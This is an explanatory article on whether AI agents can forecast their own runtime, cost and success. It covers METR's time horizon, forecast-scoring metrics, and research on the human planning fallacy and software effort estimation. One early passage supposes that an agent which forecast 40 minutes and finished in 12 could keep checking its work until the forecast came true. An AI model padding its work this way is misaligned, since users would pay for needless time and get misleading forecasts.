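# Can AI Agents Forecast How Long Their Own Tasks Will Take?

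## What it means to forecast one's own task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line, until it decides it has finished. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a date filter to a web application's search page without breaking the project's existing tests. Before the agent starts, the programmer can ask how long the job will take, what it will cost, and whether the result will work. Each answer is a forecast, an estimate of the outcome made before or during the run. A forecast is called self-prediction when the agent that makes it also does the work.

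Different people need different forecasts. Someone scheduling the work needs the duration to decide whether to wait or come back later. Someone with a fixed budget needs the cost, ideally before spending much of it. Someone choosing between agents needs both the price and the chance of success. An agent that costs $1 and succeeds half the time may be a better or worse buy than one that costs $3 and nearly always succeeds, depending on how hard failures are to notice and repair.

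### The agent and its clock

A model's harness is the software that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and records the session. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. In *AgentTime*, a benchmark of how well agents forecast and control their running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) use "agent" to mean the model inside its harness. This is a sensible unit for forecasts because running time may depend on the harness as well as the model. When they moved one model from Claude Code to Codex, its runs became longer by a median factor of 1.7, though the Codex runs also used a different provider.

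A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. A run therefore costs roughly the number of tokens the model reads and writes, multiplied by their prices.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an outside clock. For AgentTime, a timer outside the agent's sandbox ran from the task's arrival to the end of the session. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, timed a shorter span, from a request to the end of the model's response, and included network delay because an agent system would be subject to it too. Both measurements include waiting as well as the model's own generation. If the date filter takes 15 minutes, the agent may spend four of them waiting for a slow test suite and one waiting for a busy server, so its forecast has to allow for both.

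How long an agent works also depends on what the user asks for. Natural runtime is how long the agent takes with no requested duration or time limit, and duration forecasts are usually compared with it. Duration-following, which means working for as long as the user requests, is a separate skill. A retrospective estimate, given after the agent finishes, also differs from a forecast because the session may by then contain clock readings that weren't there at the start.

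Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent that forecasts its own task can change the outcome. If it predicts 40 minutes and finishes in 12, it could keep checking its work until 40 minutes have passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recognized that asking for an estimate in the same turn as the work might change how long the agent works, so in their main experiment they collected the forecast in one session and ran the task in another.

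### Why METR's time horizon is not a runtime

The best-known measure relating AI agents to time is the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes for leading models. It does not measure whether agents can forecast how long their own tasks will take, and a horizon of five hours does not mean that the model works for five hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on software tasks, from one that takes three seconds (pick the shell script out of four file names) to one that takes eight hours (speed up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips). They then recorded whether AI agents succeeded at the same tasks, and for each agent fitted the curve

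p = σ(β · (log h − log t)).

Here p is the agent's probability of success, and t is the geometric mean of the times people took in their successful attempts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so the horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The formula does not include the agent's own runtime, so an agent that solves an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs most of a day, as long as both stay within the limits of the test.

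To prevent this misreading, one of the paper's main authors explains in a note (METR, 2026) that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists the measurements, gives no runtimes for agents because these vary so much with the provider and the setup. Anthropic reported a median of about 45 seconds for a single turn in Claude Code in the months around January 2026, when METR's estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Many of those turns were no doubt small requests, so the two figures do not describe the same work, but nobody could have worked out one from the other.

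Even the human times used in this measure are uncertain. Kwa and colleagues had timed attempts for 148 of their tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for 21. In a side experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues, so the measured time depends a good deal on who does the task. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a human work week by November 2026. It adds that the human times in METR's newer set of tasks are mostly estimates, which means that for many of these tasks the time horizon itself relies on people's forecasts of how long other people would take.

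The horizon does give a rough answer to the programmer's question about success. If the date filter would take a person one hour and the agent's horizon is ten hours, the agent will probably succeed. The answer is rough because tasks that take people the same time differ so much in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, given tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that refit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range a user can learn very little from human time about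 whether the agent will succeed.

### Measuring forecasts of duration

Forecast errors are easiest to compare as factors. A forecast of 10 minutes for a 5-minute task and a forecast of 10 hours for a 5-hour task are both double the true time, although one is off by 5 minutes and the other by 5 hours. The table below uses invented data to show the true runtimes of five tasks, in minutes, and the forecasts of three forecasters. One always doubles the true time, one always answers 15 minutes, and one gives longer forecasts for longer tasks but doesn't lengthen them enough.

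| Task | True runtime | Doubling forecaster | Flat forecaster | Compressing forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt label | 3 | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Update a library | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Add the date filter | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Move a module to a new database | 45 | 90 | 15 | 30 |
| Build a small program from its manual | 75 | 150 | 15 | 50 |
| Bias factor | | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
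| Typical miss factor | | 2.00 | 2.95 | 1.82 |
| Slope | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The bias factor is the geometric mean of the ratios of forecast to true runtime, which for five tasks is the fifth root of the ratios' product. A value above 1 means overestimation, and a value below 1 means underestimation. The flat forecaster's ratios are 5, 3, 1, 1/3 and 1/5. Their product is 1, so the bias factor is 1, which means no bias, even though the forecaster is right about only one task. An ordinary average of the same ratios is 1.9, which would suggest heavy overestimation. Researchers prefer the geometric mean here because it lets a forecast three times too high cancel one three times too low.

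The typical miss factor is also a geometric mean, but ratios below 1 are first inverted so that errors do not cancel. The flat forecaster's ratios become 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5, and their geometric mean is 2.95, so a typical forecast is too high or too low by a factor of about three. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call this factor "deviation". It is never smaller than the bias, and it equals the bias when every miss goes the same way, as with the doubling forecaster.

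The slope describes how strongly forecasts grow as true durations grow. It comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithms,

log f = α + β · log t + ε,

where f is the forecast, t the true runtime, ε the scatter around the line and β the slope. (This β has nothing to do with the one in METR's curve.) With a slope of 1, a task that takes ten times longer gets a forecast ten times longer. With a slope of 0.5 it gets one only about three times longer, and with a slope of 0 the forecast does not move. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also call the slope the "compression exponent", and they point out that a slope of 1 is no proof of accuracy, since forecasts that are always twice the runtime have it too. Perfect agreement also needs α to be zero and the scatter to vanish.

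Of the three, the compressing forecaster has the best typical miss factor. But a user who has watched the doubling forecaster for a while can halve every answer and be exactly right. No correction can get any information out of the flat forecaster. If an agent's tasks all took around 15 minutes, the flat forecaster would have an excellent typical miss factor but still wouldn't help a user tell a short job from a long one. The same arithmetic works for forecasts of tokens or dollars.

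### Measuring forecasts of success

A forecast of success is a probability, and it needs a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as success. For the date filter, the rule might be that it passes a set of tests the agent has not seen. Many tasks have no natural pass mark. Of the 18 benchmarks in AgentTime, 11 define pass and fail, and the other seven report only a score. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added no pass marks of their own, because they would have been choosing them after the tasks had been graded.

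If the agent gives the date filter a 70% chance and then fails, nobody can tell whether the 70% was wrong without looking at many other tasks. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of all tasks given a 70% chance should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked success had a higher stated probability than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

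If an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at six, a forecaster who gave every task a 60% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because the forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures. A second forecaster gave 80% to five tasks, of which four succeeded, and 40% to the other five, of which two succeeded. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but discriminates somewhat between successes and failures. The six successes and four failures form 24 success-failure pairs. The success had the higher probability in 12 pairs, and the probabilities were tied in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

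The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and answering 50% every time always scores 0.25. The forecaster who gave 60% throughout scores 0.24, and the one who used 80% and 40% scores 0.20. A forecaster who gave 99% to all six successes and 90% to all four failures has a perfect AUROC of 1, because every success got a higher probability than every failure. But its Brier score is 0.32, worse than either of the others, because the probabilities it gave to the failures were far too high. As with the doubling of durations, a user with a record of past forecasts could correct for this error, here by treating a 90% forecast as a warning of failure.

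Brier scores also depend on how hard the tasks are for the agent. If an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks, forecasting 95% every time scores below 0.05 without any foresight about particular tasks. Comparing two agents' scores can therefore mislead when one agent is better at the tasks.

### Ranges, and where a forecast comes from

A single-number forecast doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A prediction interval does, by giving a range for the outcome and a confidence level, such as "between 8 and 50 minutes, with 80% confidence". Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such ranges. Intervals at 80% confidence should cover about 80% of outcomes, and a forecaster whose intervals cover only half is overconfident. Suppose the compressing forecaster in the table turns each forecast into a range, from the forecast divided by 2.5 to the forecast times 2.5. These ranges contain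 four of the five true runtimes and miss only the 3-minute task. The flat forecaster can also cover four of the five by giving a range of 4 to 80 minutes for every task. Comparing the two therefore requires looking at the width of the intervals as well as their coverage. The longest time in the flat forecaster's range is 20 times the shortest, compared with about 6 times for the compressing forecaster. Scoring rules for whole probability distributions account for accuracy and width together.

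Discussions of agents' forecasts use three terms from the psychology of human estimates. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even though similar tasks took longer. An agent takes the inside view when it forecasts from the details of the task, for example by reading the code for the search page, listing the steps the date filter needs, and adding up the minutes. It takes the outside view when it forecasts from the record of similar past tasks, called the reference class, which here might be the last twenty small features the same agent added to the same application.

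## How well people forecast the length of their own work

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Department of Defense that they published as an article in 1979, they described the inside and outside views, which they called the "internal" and "external" approaches. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel knows something about its author and plot, and also something about how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that most people rely on what they know about the particular novel, even when they know very little.

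The internal approach makes plans too optimistic because small risks add up. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten such risks, all independent and each with a 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That outcome is still more likely than any particular combination of delays, so it is natural to plan for it. According to Kahneman and Tversky, planners who add a margin for delays usually add too little because they stay too close to their first estimate.

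Kahneman and Tversky relied more on argument than on data. For planning, they cited the familiar habits of scientists and writers, and one study of engineers who underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take. Experiments on people's own projects came later.

### Students' forecasts of their own projects

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. They also asked for one date if everything went as well as it possibly could and another if everything went as poorly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates. On average, the students submitted 55.5 days after the call.

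| Forecast requested | Mean forecast, in days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The average thesis took 64% longer than the average best guess, and fewer than half the students finished by even their worst-case date. The true gap was larger, because the averages leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and actual times. Asking for the worst case removed most of the bias but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The worst-case dates missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best guesses, because some students were now much too pessimistic.

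A thesis is an unusual project, so Buehler and colleagues next asked 104 students to name a school project and a private one, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The students expected the school projects to take 5.8 days and reported finishing them in 10.7. For the private projects, they expected 5.0 days and reported 9.2. On average they were 74% sure of meeting their forecasts for school projects, but met 37% of them. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were no less optimistic than the others, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to look good.

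These are calendar times, so they reflect more than the hours spent working. Someone who finishes an essay five days late may have misjudged how long the writing would take or how much free time they would have, or may have put the essay off. Among students whose school project had a deadline, completion times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), while forecasts correlated only weakly with them (0.23). An AI agent usually starts at once and works without interruption, so some of the causes of these students' errors don't apply when an agent forecasts its own runtime.

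Buehler and colleagues had 78 students say their thoughts into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74% of the thoughts on the usable tapes concerned the future, and nearly all of those were plans for getting the work done. Only 3% concerned possible problems, and 7% the student's past experience. These results fit the inside view very well, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the errors, because students who met their forecasts did not mention the past significantly more often than those who missed them. The errors were also smaller this time, perhaps because the students had written down the deadline before forecasting. Those who finished took 7.1 days instead of the expected 6.0.

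When the students recalled earlier projects that had run late, they tended to blame outside and temporary causes. A student who blames a broken printer for last term's delay, for example, sees no reason to expect another this term. Buehler and colleagues argue that people can therefore know that they are usually late and still believe their current forecast. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when they had students connect past experience to the forecast, which is one of several methods for reducing human forecasting error.

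### Overruns in software projects

Software companies have compared estimates with results for decades. They mostly estimate effort, the total hours of work, which is closer than a calendar date to what an agent forecasts. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) collected ten surveys from six Western countries. Between 60% and 80% of projects ran over budget or schedule, and the average overrun was typically 30–40%. In the two surveys that counted them, 10% and 14% of projects came in under budget.

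Later figures are similar. Moløkken-Østvold, Jørgensen and colleagues interviewed managers about 52 projects at 18 companies for *A survey on software estimation in the Norwegian industry*, and found that projects took on average 41% more effort than estimated. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, published in IEEE Software, puts the average overrun at around 30% and finds little change in accuracy since the 1980s.

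A much higher number comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy whose 1994 "Chaos Report" put the average cost overrun at 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen could not learn how Standish had chosen its projects, because the company called this a business secret. Its questionnaire also seemed to let respondents record a project that finished early only as one with "less than 20% overrun", which would push the average up. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken discuss the same result as an overrun of 189%. One likely reason is that total cost was confused with overrun, since a project that costs 189% of its estimate has overrun by 89%.

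The more modest figures have problems too. None of the ten surveys drew a random sample, and reported response rates ranged from about 23% to 51%. Most relied on managers' questionnaire answers about their own projects, and managers have some reason to play down an overrun. Still, the error is in the same direction nearly everywhere, so 30–40% is a reasonable rough figure for projects of this kind.

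*A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) found 15 studies that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. The experts won in experiments where nobody had fitted the model to the organization's own past projects. Where researchers had fitted it, the model did at least as well, but the "experts" were then often students, or professionals working from unfamiliar descriptions. In many other fields, including clinical diagnosis, simple formulas have regularly matched or beaten experts. Jørgensen attributes the difference to particulars of software work that a general formula leaves out, such as which programmer likes to polish the work beyond what the customer asked for. The models also predict software effort rather poorly, so some of the error in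 human estimates probably reflects how unpredictable the work is.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People generally give ranges that are too narrow, even when the work is hard to predict. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, for quantities such as the distance between two cities, more than 25% of the true values typically fall outside, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right.

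Programmers seldom get that kind of feedback. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004) searched more than 100 projects at six organizations and found only three that had estimated a minimum and maximum effort for each activity and logged the actual effort in a comparable way. The estimators on these projects had not given a confidence level, beyond saying that effort outside the range should be very unlikely. The ranges contained the actual effort for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities on the three projects. In 13 student projects, the teams explicitly gave 90% intervals, which contained the actual effort 62% of the time on average.

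The three industrial projects' total estimates were off by only 6–15%, and when an activity fell outside its range, it was, if anything, more likely to have taken less effort than the minimum than more than the maximum. People can therefore be overconfident without underestimating the work, and vice versa. Correcting overconfidence can also require very wide ranges. To cover 90% of its activities, one project would have needed ranges about three times as wide as the estimates themselves, or about 30 hours for a 10-hour estimate. Its actual ranges were, on average, about a third as wide as the estimate.

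Jørgensen and colleagues gave 20 software professionals the specification of a project that their company had already completed, without telling them that it had taken about 2,400 hours. All 20 best guesses were too low, ranging from 220 to 2,286 hours. Each person also gave a range that was meant to be 90% certain to contain the actual figure, but only two of the ranges did. Both came from managers who dealt with customers and contracts, rather than from developers or project managers. The developers had broken the work down in more detail, and Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that they left out activities they hadn't thought of, which a comparison with whole projects would have included without listing them. The experiment covered only one project, though, and bad luck may have added to its 2,400 hours.

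The confidence level people are asked for may have very little effect on the range they give. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of students to estimate the same programming task with 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence. The median width of the range was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in the other three. If possible efforts followed a normal distribution, an accurate 99% range would be almost four times as wide as an accurate 50% range. Each student saw only one confidence level, so they may well understand the difference between 50% and 99% when they see both. Some professionals knowingly give ranges that are too narrow. One developer explained in an interview that a very wide range would look like incompetence and be useless to the project manager.

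### Short tasks, long tasks and noise

Nearly all the evidence so far points towards underestimation, but it comes mostly from projects that took days or months. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, reviewed research on time predictions across several fields. Studies in engineering and management reported underestimation more often than overestimation, but studies in psychology did not. It is therefore doubtful that people have a general tendency to underestimate. AI agents, by contrast, mostly overestimate their own runtimes.

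Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also question the finding that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, because noise alone can produce it. Suppose a clerk forecasts 60 minutes for each of ten identical batches of forms, but interruptions vary, so five batches take 40 minutes and five take 90. The clerk can't tell in advance which will take longer, and 60 minutes is a good forecast, too high by a factor of 1.5 half the time and too low by the same factor the other half. But a researcher who sorts the batches by how long they took will find that the clerk overestimated the short ones and underestimated the long ones.

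The same thing happens when the tasks really do differ in size. Write the logarithm of a task's true duration as

log t = s + u,

where s is the part that someone could know beforehand and u is luck, unrelated to s. The best possible forecaster answers log f = s. When a researcher fits forecasts against true durations, as in the definition of the slope, the result is

β = Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(u)),

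where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If luck varies as much as the knowable part, the slope is 0.5, even though nobody could have made better forecasts. A slope below 1 is therefore no proof of bad judgment.

Fitting durations against forecasts instead gives this forecaster a slope of exactly 1, but this fit has a similar problem because forecasts are noisy too. Suppose every batch of forms takes exactly 60 minutes and the clerk's forecasts vary between 40 and 90. When the batches are sorted by forecast, those forecast to be long look overestimated and those forecast to be short look underestimated, which is the reverse of the usual finding. Real durations and forecasts are both noisy, so a researcher has to know roughly how noisy each is before drawing strong conclusions from the slope.

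Experimenters can avoid the trap by setting the size of the task themselves, such as how many sheets of paper people have to count. People in these experiments are still more optimistic about the larger tasks, so the effect is partly real. The effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because, as Kahneman and Tversky point out, the less a forecaster can tell about a particular case, the closer the forecast should be to the average for its class. A programmer who can barely tell a two-hour bug from a ten-hour one will forecast better by choosing a number in the middle for both than by trusting a vague impression.

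### Rival explanations

The average thesis was three weeks late, which noise cannot explain. One explanation is that people enjoy believing a task will be easy. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes that this pleasure outweighs the harm of planning badly. The theory predicts that people will forecast more realistically when paid for accuracy and less realistically when paid to finish fast, and existing experiments are consistent with both predictions. People also seem to be optimistic only about their own work, which supports the theory. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to forecast when other students would finish, the observers predicted dates that were too late. But the observers also made more use of the students' past record than the students themselves did, so the result fits equally well with the explanation that people doing the work are busy planning it and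 don't think about how earlier work went.

Both explanations assume that people could forecast well from their memories if they tried. But perhaps the memories are wrong. If someone remembers a three-hour job as taking two hours, a forecast based on that memory will be an hour short when the next job also takes three. Roy and Christenfeld's results fit this account, since the same reversal at about two minutes appeared in both remembered and predicted durations. Strictly speaking, though, this isn't the planning fallacy, in which, as *Backward planning* notes, people realize that similar tasks took longer. In a classroom survey, Buehler's students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, so many of them did realize it. Both accounts can be right, because people may remember being late without remembering how long the work took.

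People can misjudge how a tool affected their speed even after finishing the work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Comparing two ways of working is harder than judging how long one job took, but the programmers made this mistake even after working both ways. The result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up later that year and reported in February 2026 that the raw results suggested a speed-up. It considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to take part, or held back certain tasks, if it meant working without AI.

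Another problem with commercial estimates is that the person giving the number may not be trying to predict anything. A company bidding for a contract wants a price low enough to win, and a manager may want a target that keeps people working hard. Jørgensen found that software companies often don't distinguish between the bid, the plan and the most likely effort. In Moløkken and Jørgensen's experience, many projects start with a realistic estimate, but managers find it too high and press the estimators to lower it. The recorded estimate then makes the estimators look optimistic, even though their original forecast was realistic.

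Overruns can occur even when every forecast is honest and unbiased. Suppose a job would take any of five companies 1,000 hours, and they estimate 700, 850, 1,000, 1,150 and 1,300 hours, which average to the correct figure. If the customer chooses the lowest bid, the project overruns by 43%. If only the winner's estimate goes into the records, anyone who surveys them will conclude that the industry underestimates. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) makes this argument for transport projects and uses a database of projects to show that the effect may be substantial. Some bias of this kind is bound to arise whenever forecasts help decide which projects go ahead.

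Selection and customer pressure can't explain why the students finished their theses late, since nobody chose them for their early dates and no customer pressed them for a low estimate. But we can't tell from their results how much of a 30–40% software overrun is psychological. An employee who estimates a task already assigned to them, with no contract at stake, is probably closer to the students, while most of the error in a company's winning bid may come from pressure and selection.

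### The limits of project records

Project records can't show for certain how well people forecast, because an estimate changes the work being estimated. If a team has estimated 1,000 hours and its managers care about accuracy, it can leave out a feature or test less thoroughly as it nears the limit. The project then takes 1,000 hours, and the forecast counts as perfect. Jørgensen describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy and notes that it gives experts an advantage over models in some of the comparisons, because the team worked to the expert's estimate and never saw the model's. A generous estimate can also lead a team to use up the spare time. The surveys recorded hardly anything about whether projects delivered what they had promised, so it's hard to say how often estimates change the work in these ways.

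The task itself also changes. Customers ask for new features, or discover halfway through that they wanted something else, so the final hours include work that nobody estimated. In one of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed, respondents blamed cost overruns on optimistic estimates (51%) about as often as on changes to the design or implementation (50%). Such answers need some caution, because the reasons researchers find can depend on whom they ask and which method they use. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found this in *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error*, which studied one company using interviews, written reports on 68 projects and a statistical analysis.

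The records often don't make clear what the "estimate" was. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, argue that the software industry uses the word so loosely that figures for estimation accuracy are difficult to interpret. If one company records the effort it thinks most likely and another records the price that won the contract, the second will appear to have worse forecasters, even if its programmers predict their own work just as well.

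## Experiments on making people's time estimates better

People often know that they usually finish late but still expect to finish the next job on time. Most methods for improving time estimates therefore try to get people to use what they know about earlier jobs. Experimenters have found it easier to remove people's bias than to make their typical error smaller.

### Connecting earlier tasks to this one

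Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline in one or two weeks, and asked when they would finish it. The computer secretly recorded when each student finished. A control group made forecasts immediately. A recall group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and was told to keep this in mind. A linking group also described this, worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished at that time.

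| | Control | Recall | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast, in days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Mean actual time, in days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the forecast time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Mean size of the error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recall alone made no clear difference. The recall group had just written that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, yet their forecasts were as optimistic as the control group's. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a similar case in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*. Canadians who expected a tax refund said they usually finished their tax forms about two weeks before the due date. They predicted that they would finish a month before it that year, but again finished about two weeks before.

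Linking removed the bias, but the average error stayed at about two days because the students now erred in both directions. The students may not have used their own records. Even in the linking group, forecasts did not correlate significantly with how early a student usually finished, and only one student in eight mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts. Perhaps writing the story made them more cautious. Asking thesis writers for a worst-case date had much the same effect.

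The method takes a few minutes and needs only some memory of similar tasks. It would help a teacher predict a class's average finishing time, but the experiment gives little reason to think it would help predict when a particular student will finish.

### Listing the steps

Another method, called unpacking, is to list the parts of a task before estimating the whole. Someone asked how long it takes to host a dinner may think only of the cooking, but will probably also allow time for shopping and washing up if they list all three first. The idea comes from support theory. According to this theory, people judge an event by the description they have in mind, so a fuller description makes them give more weight to the event's parts. Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people who unpacked a task gave longer estimates and underestimated less, as Moher recounts in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal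 predictions*.

Later results are mixed. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to surveys with or without an unpacked to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events rather than gaps in the estimator's knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were closer to the actual times. If unpacking lengthens estimates, it could make forecasts worse for tasks that people already overestimate.

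Unpacking also doesn't seem to make people less overconfident. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students for probability distributions of their own working time, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the most extreme 1% at either end of these distributions, where only 2% should have fallen. Splitting the project into subtasks did not help, and neither did changing the wording or order of the questions or training the students in estimation. Only a procedure that encouraged them to set generous upper and lower limits helped. Even with attention to the limits, according to Jørgensen and Moløkken, ranges meant to contain 98% of the actual times contained only about 70%, up from about 60%.

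Connolly and Dean argue that the ranges are narrow because people stop before they have thought of enough ways the work could go. A list of subtasks has the same weakness, because it contains only the steps someone thought of.

### Asking how long similar projects took

Reference class forecasting gets around this problem because the records of finished projects already include the time spent on forgotten steps. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies overruns in large construction projects, developed the procedure from Kahneman and Tversky's outside view. The planner chooses a class of similar finished projects, collects the ratios of their actual to their estimated times, and multiplies the new estimate by those ratios. Suppose a city expects to build a tram line in four years. If half of comparable lines took more than 1.4 times as long as estimated, and a fifth took more than 1.8 times as long, the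 city has an even chance of finishing within 5.6 years and an 80% chance of finishing within 7.2.

Jørgensen and Moløkken retell Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, in which a team was writing a school textbook and curriculum on thinking under uncertainty. Its members estimated that a first version would take 18 months to three years. The leader then asked one member, a curriculum expert, how long other teams had taken. Most of the teams the expert could think of had never finished, and the rest had taken five to nine years. The answer surprised even the expert, who had known these facts but hadn't thought to use them.

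The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking only how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the present one. But this method can also produce bad forecasts. Buehler's students remembered finishing similar assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the computer tutorial nearly four days before its deadline. Forecasts based only on their remembered record would have been far too pessimistic.

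Kahneman and Tversky's advice to stay close to the class average when a case is hard to judge gives a compromise between the two views:

f = m + r · (g − m).

Here f is the corrected forecast, m is the average for the class, g is the forecast based on the particular case, and r is the correlation between such case-based forecasts and the actual results. If similar jobs take 20 hours on average, the case-based forecast is 8 hours, and r is 0.5, the corrected forecast is 14 hours. It would be 20 hours if r were 0 and 8 if r were 1. The formula assumes that the case-based forecasts vary about as much as the actual times do.

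Using past projects more formally does not always make estimates more accurate. *A project effort estimation study* compared several ways of using past experience in software projects, from a rough figure for a project's size to a stored record of seven earlier projects. The average error was between 14% and 19% whichever method the planners used. But with so few projects, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

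### Ranges calculated from past errors

Past errors can also show how wide a range should be. Suppose a programmer has recorded the estimated and actual hours for 20 tasks and divides the actual hours by the estimate for each one. If the second-lowest ratio is 0.8 and the second-highest is 2.5, a new task with an estimate of 10 hours gets an 80% range of 8 to 25 hours. The range is lopsided because this programmer's tasks have tended to overrun.

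In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution of Previous Estimation Accuracy*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested a version of this method on records of 145 software projects. They grouped the projects by size and by whether the estimate came from expert judgment or a more structured method. For each project, they calculated a range from the estimation errors on the other projects in its group. The 90% ranges contained the actual effort 85% of the time, and the 60% ranges contained it 58% of the time. This test was probably somewhat easier than real forecasting, because they didn't know the order of the projects and couldn't exclude later ones when calculating each range.

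Jørgensen and Sjøberg then compared the method with the judgment of 13 software professionals, who estimated ten tasks from another company and were told the actual effort after each. On the last five tasks, the professionals' own 90% ranges contained the actual effort 68% of the time. Ranges calculated from each person's earlier errors contained it 82% of the time, although each calculation could use only five to nine errors. But the median width of the calculated ranges was 2.8 times the estimate, compared with 1.3 times for the professionals' own. When they lowered the confidence level until the calculated ranges also contained 68% of the outcomes, these ranges were still wider, at 1.7 times the estimate. The professionals seem to have had some idea of which tasks were more uncertain, but they underestimated how uncertain the tasks were overall.

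A statistical model that predicted effort from lines of code also had too little data. Its ranges contained the actual effort for four of the five tasks, but their median width was six times the estimate. For a task estimated at 100 hours, the range would be roughly 17 to 600 hours, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

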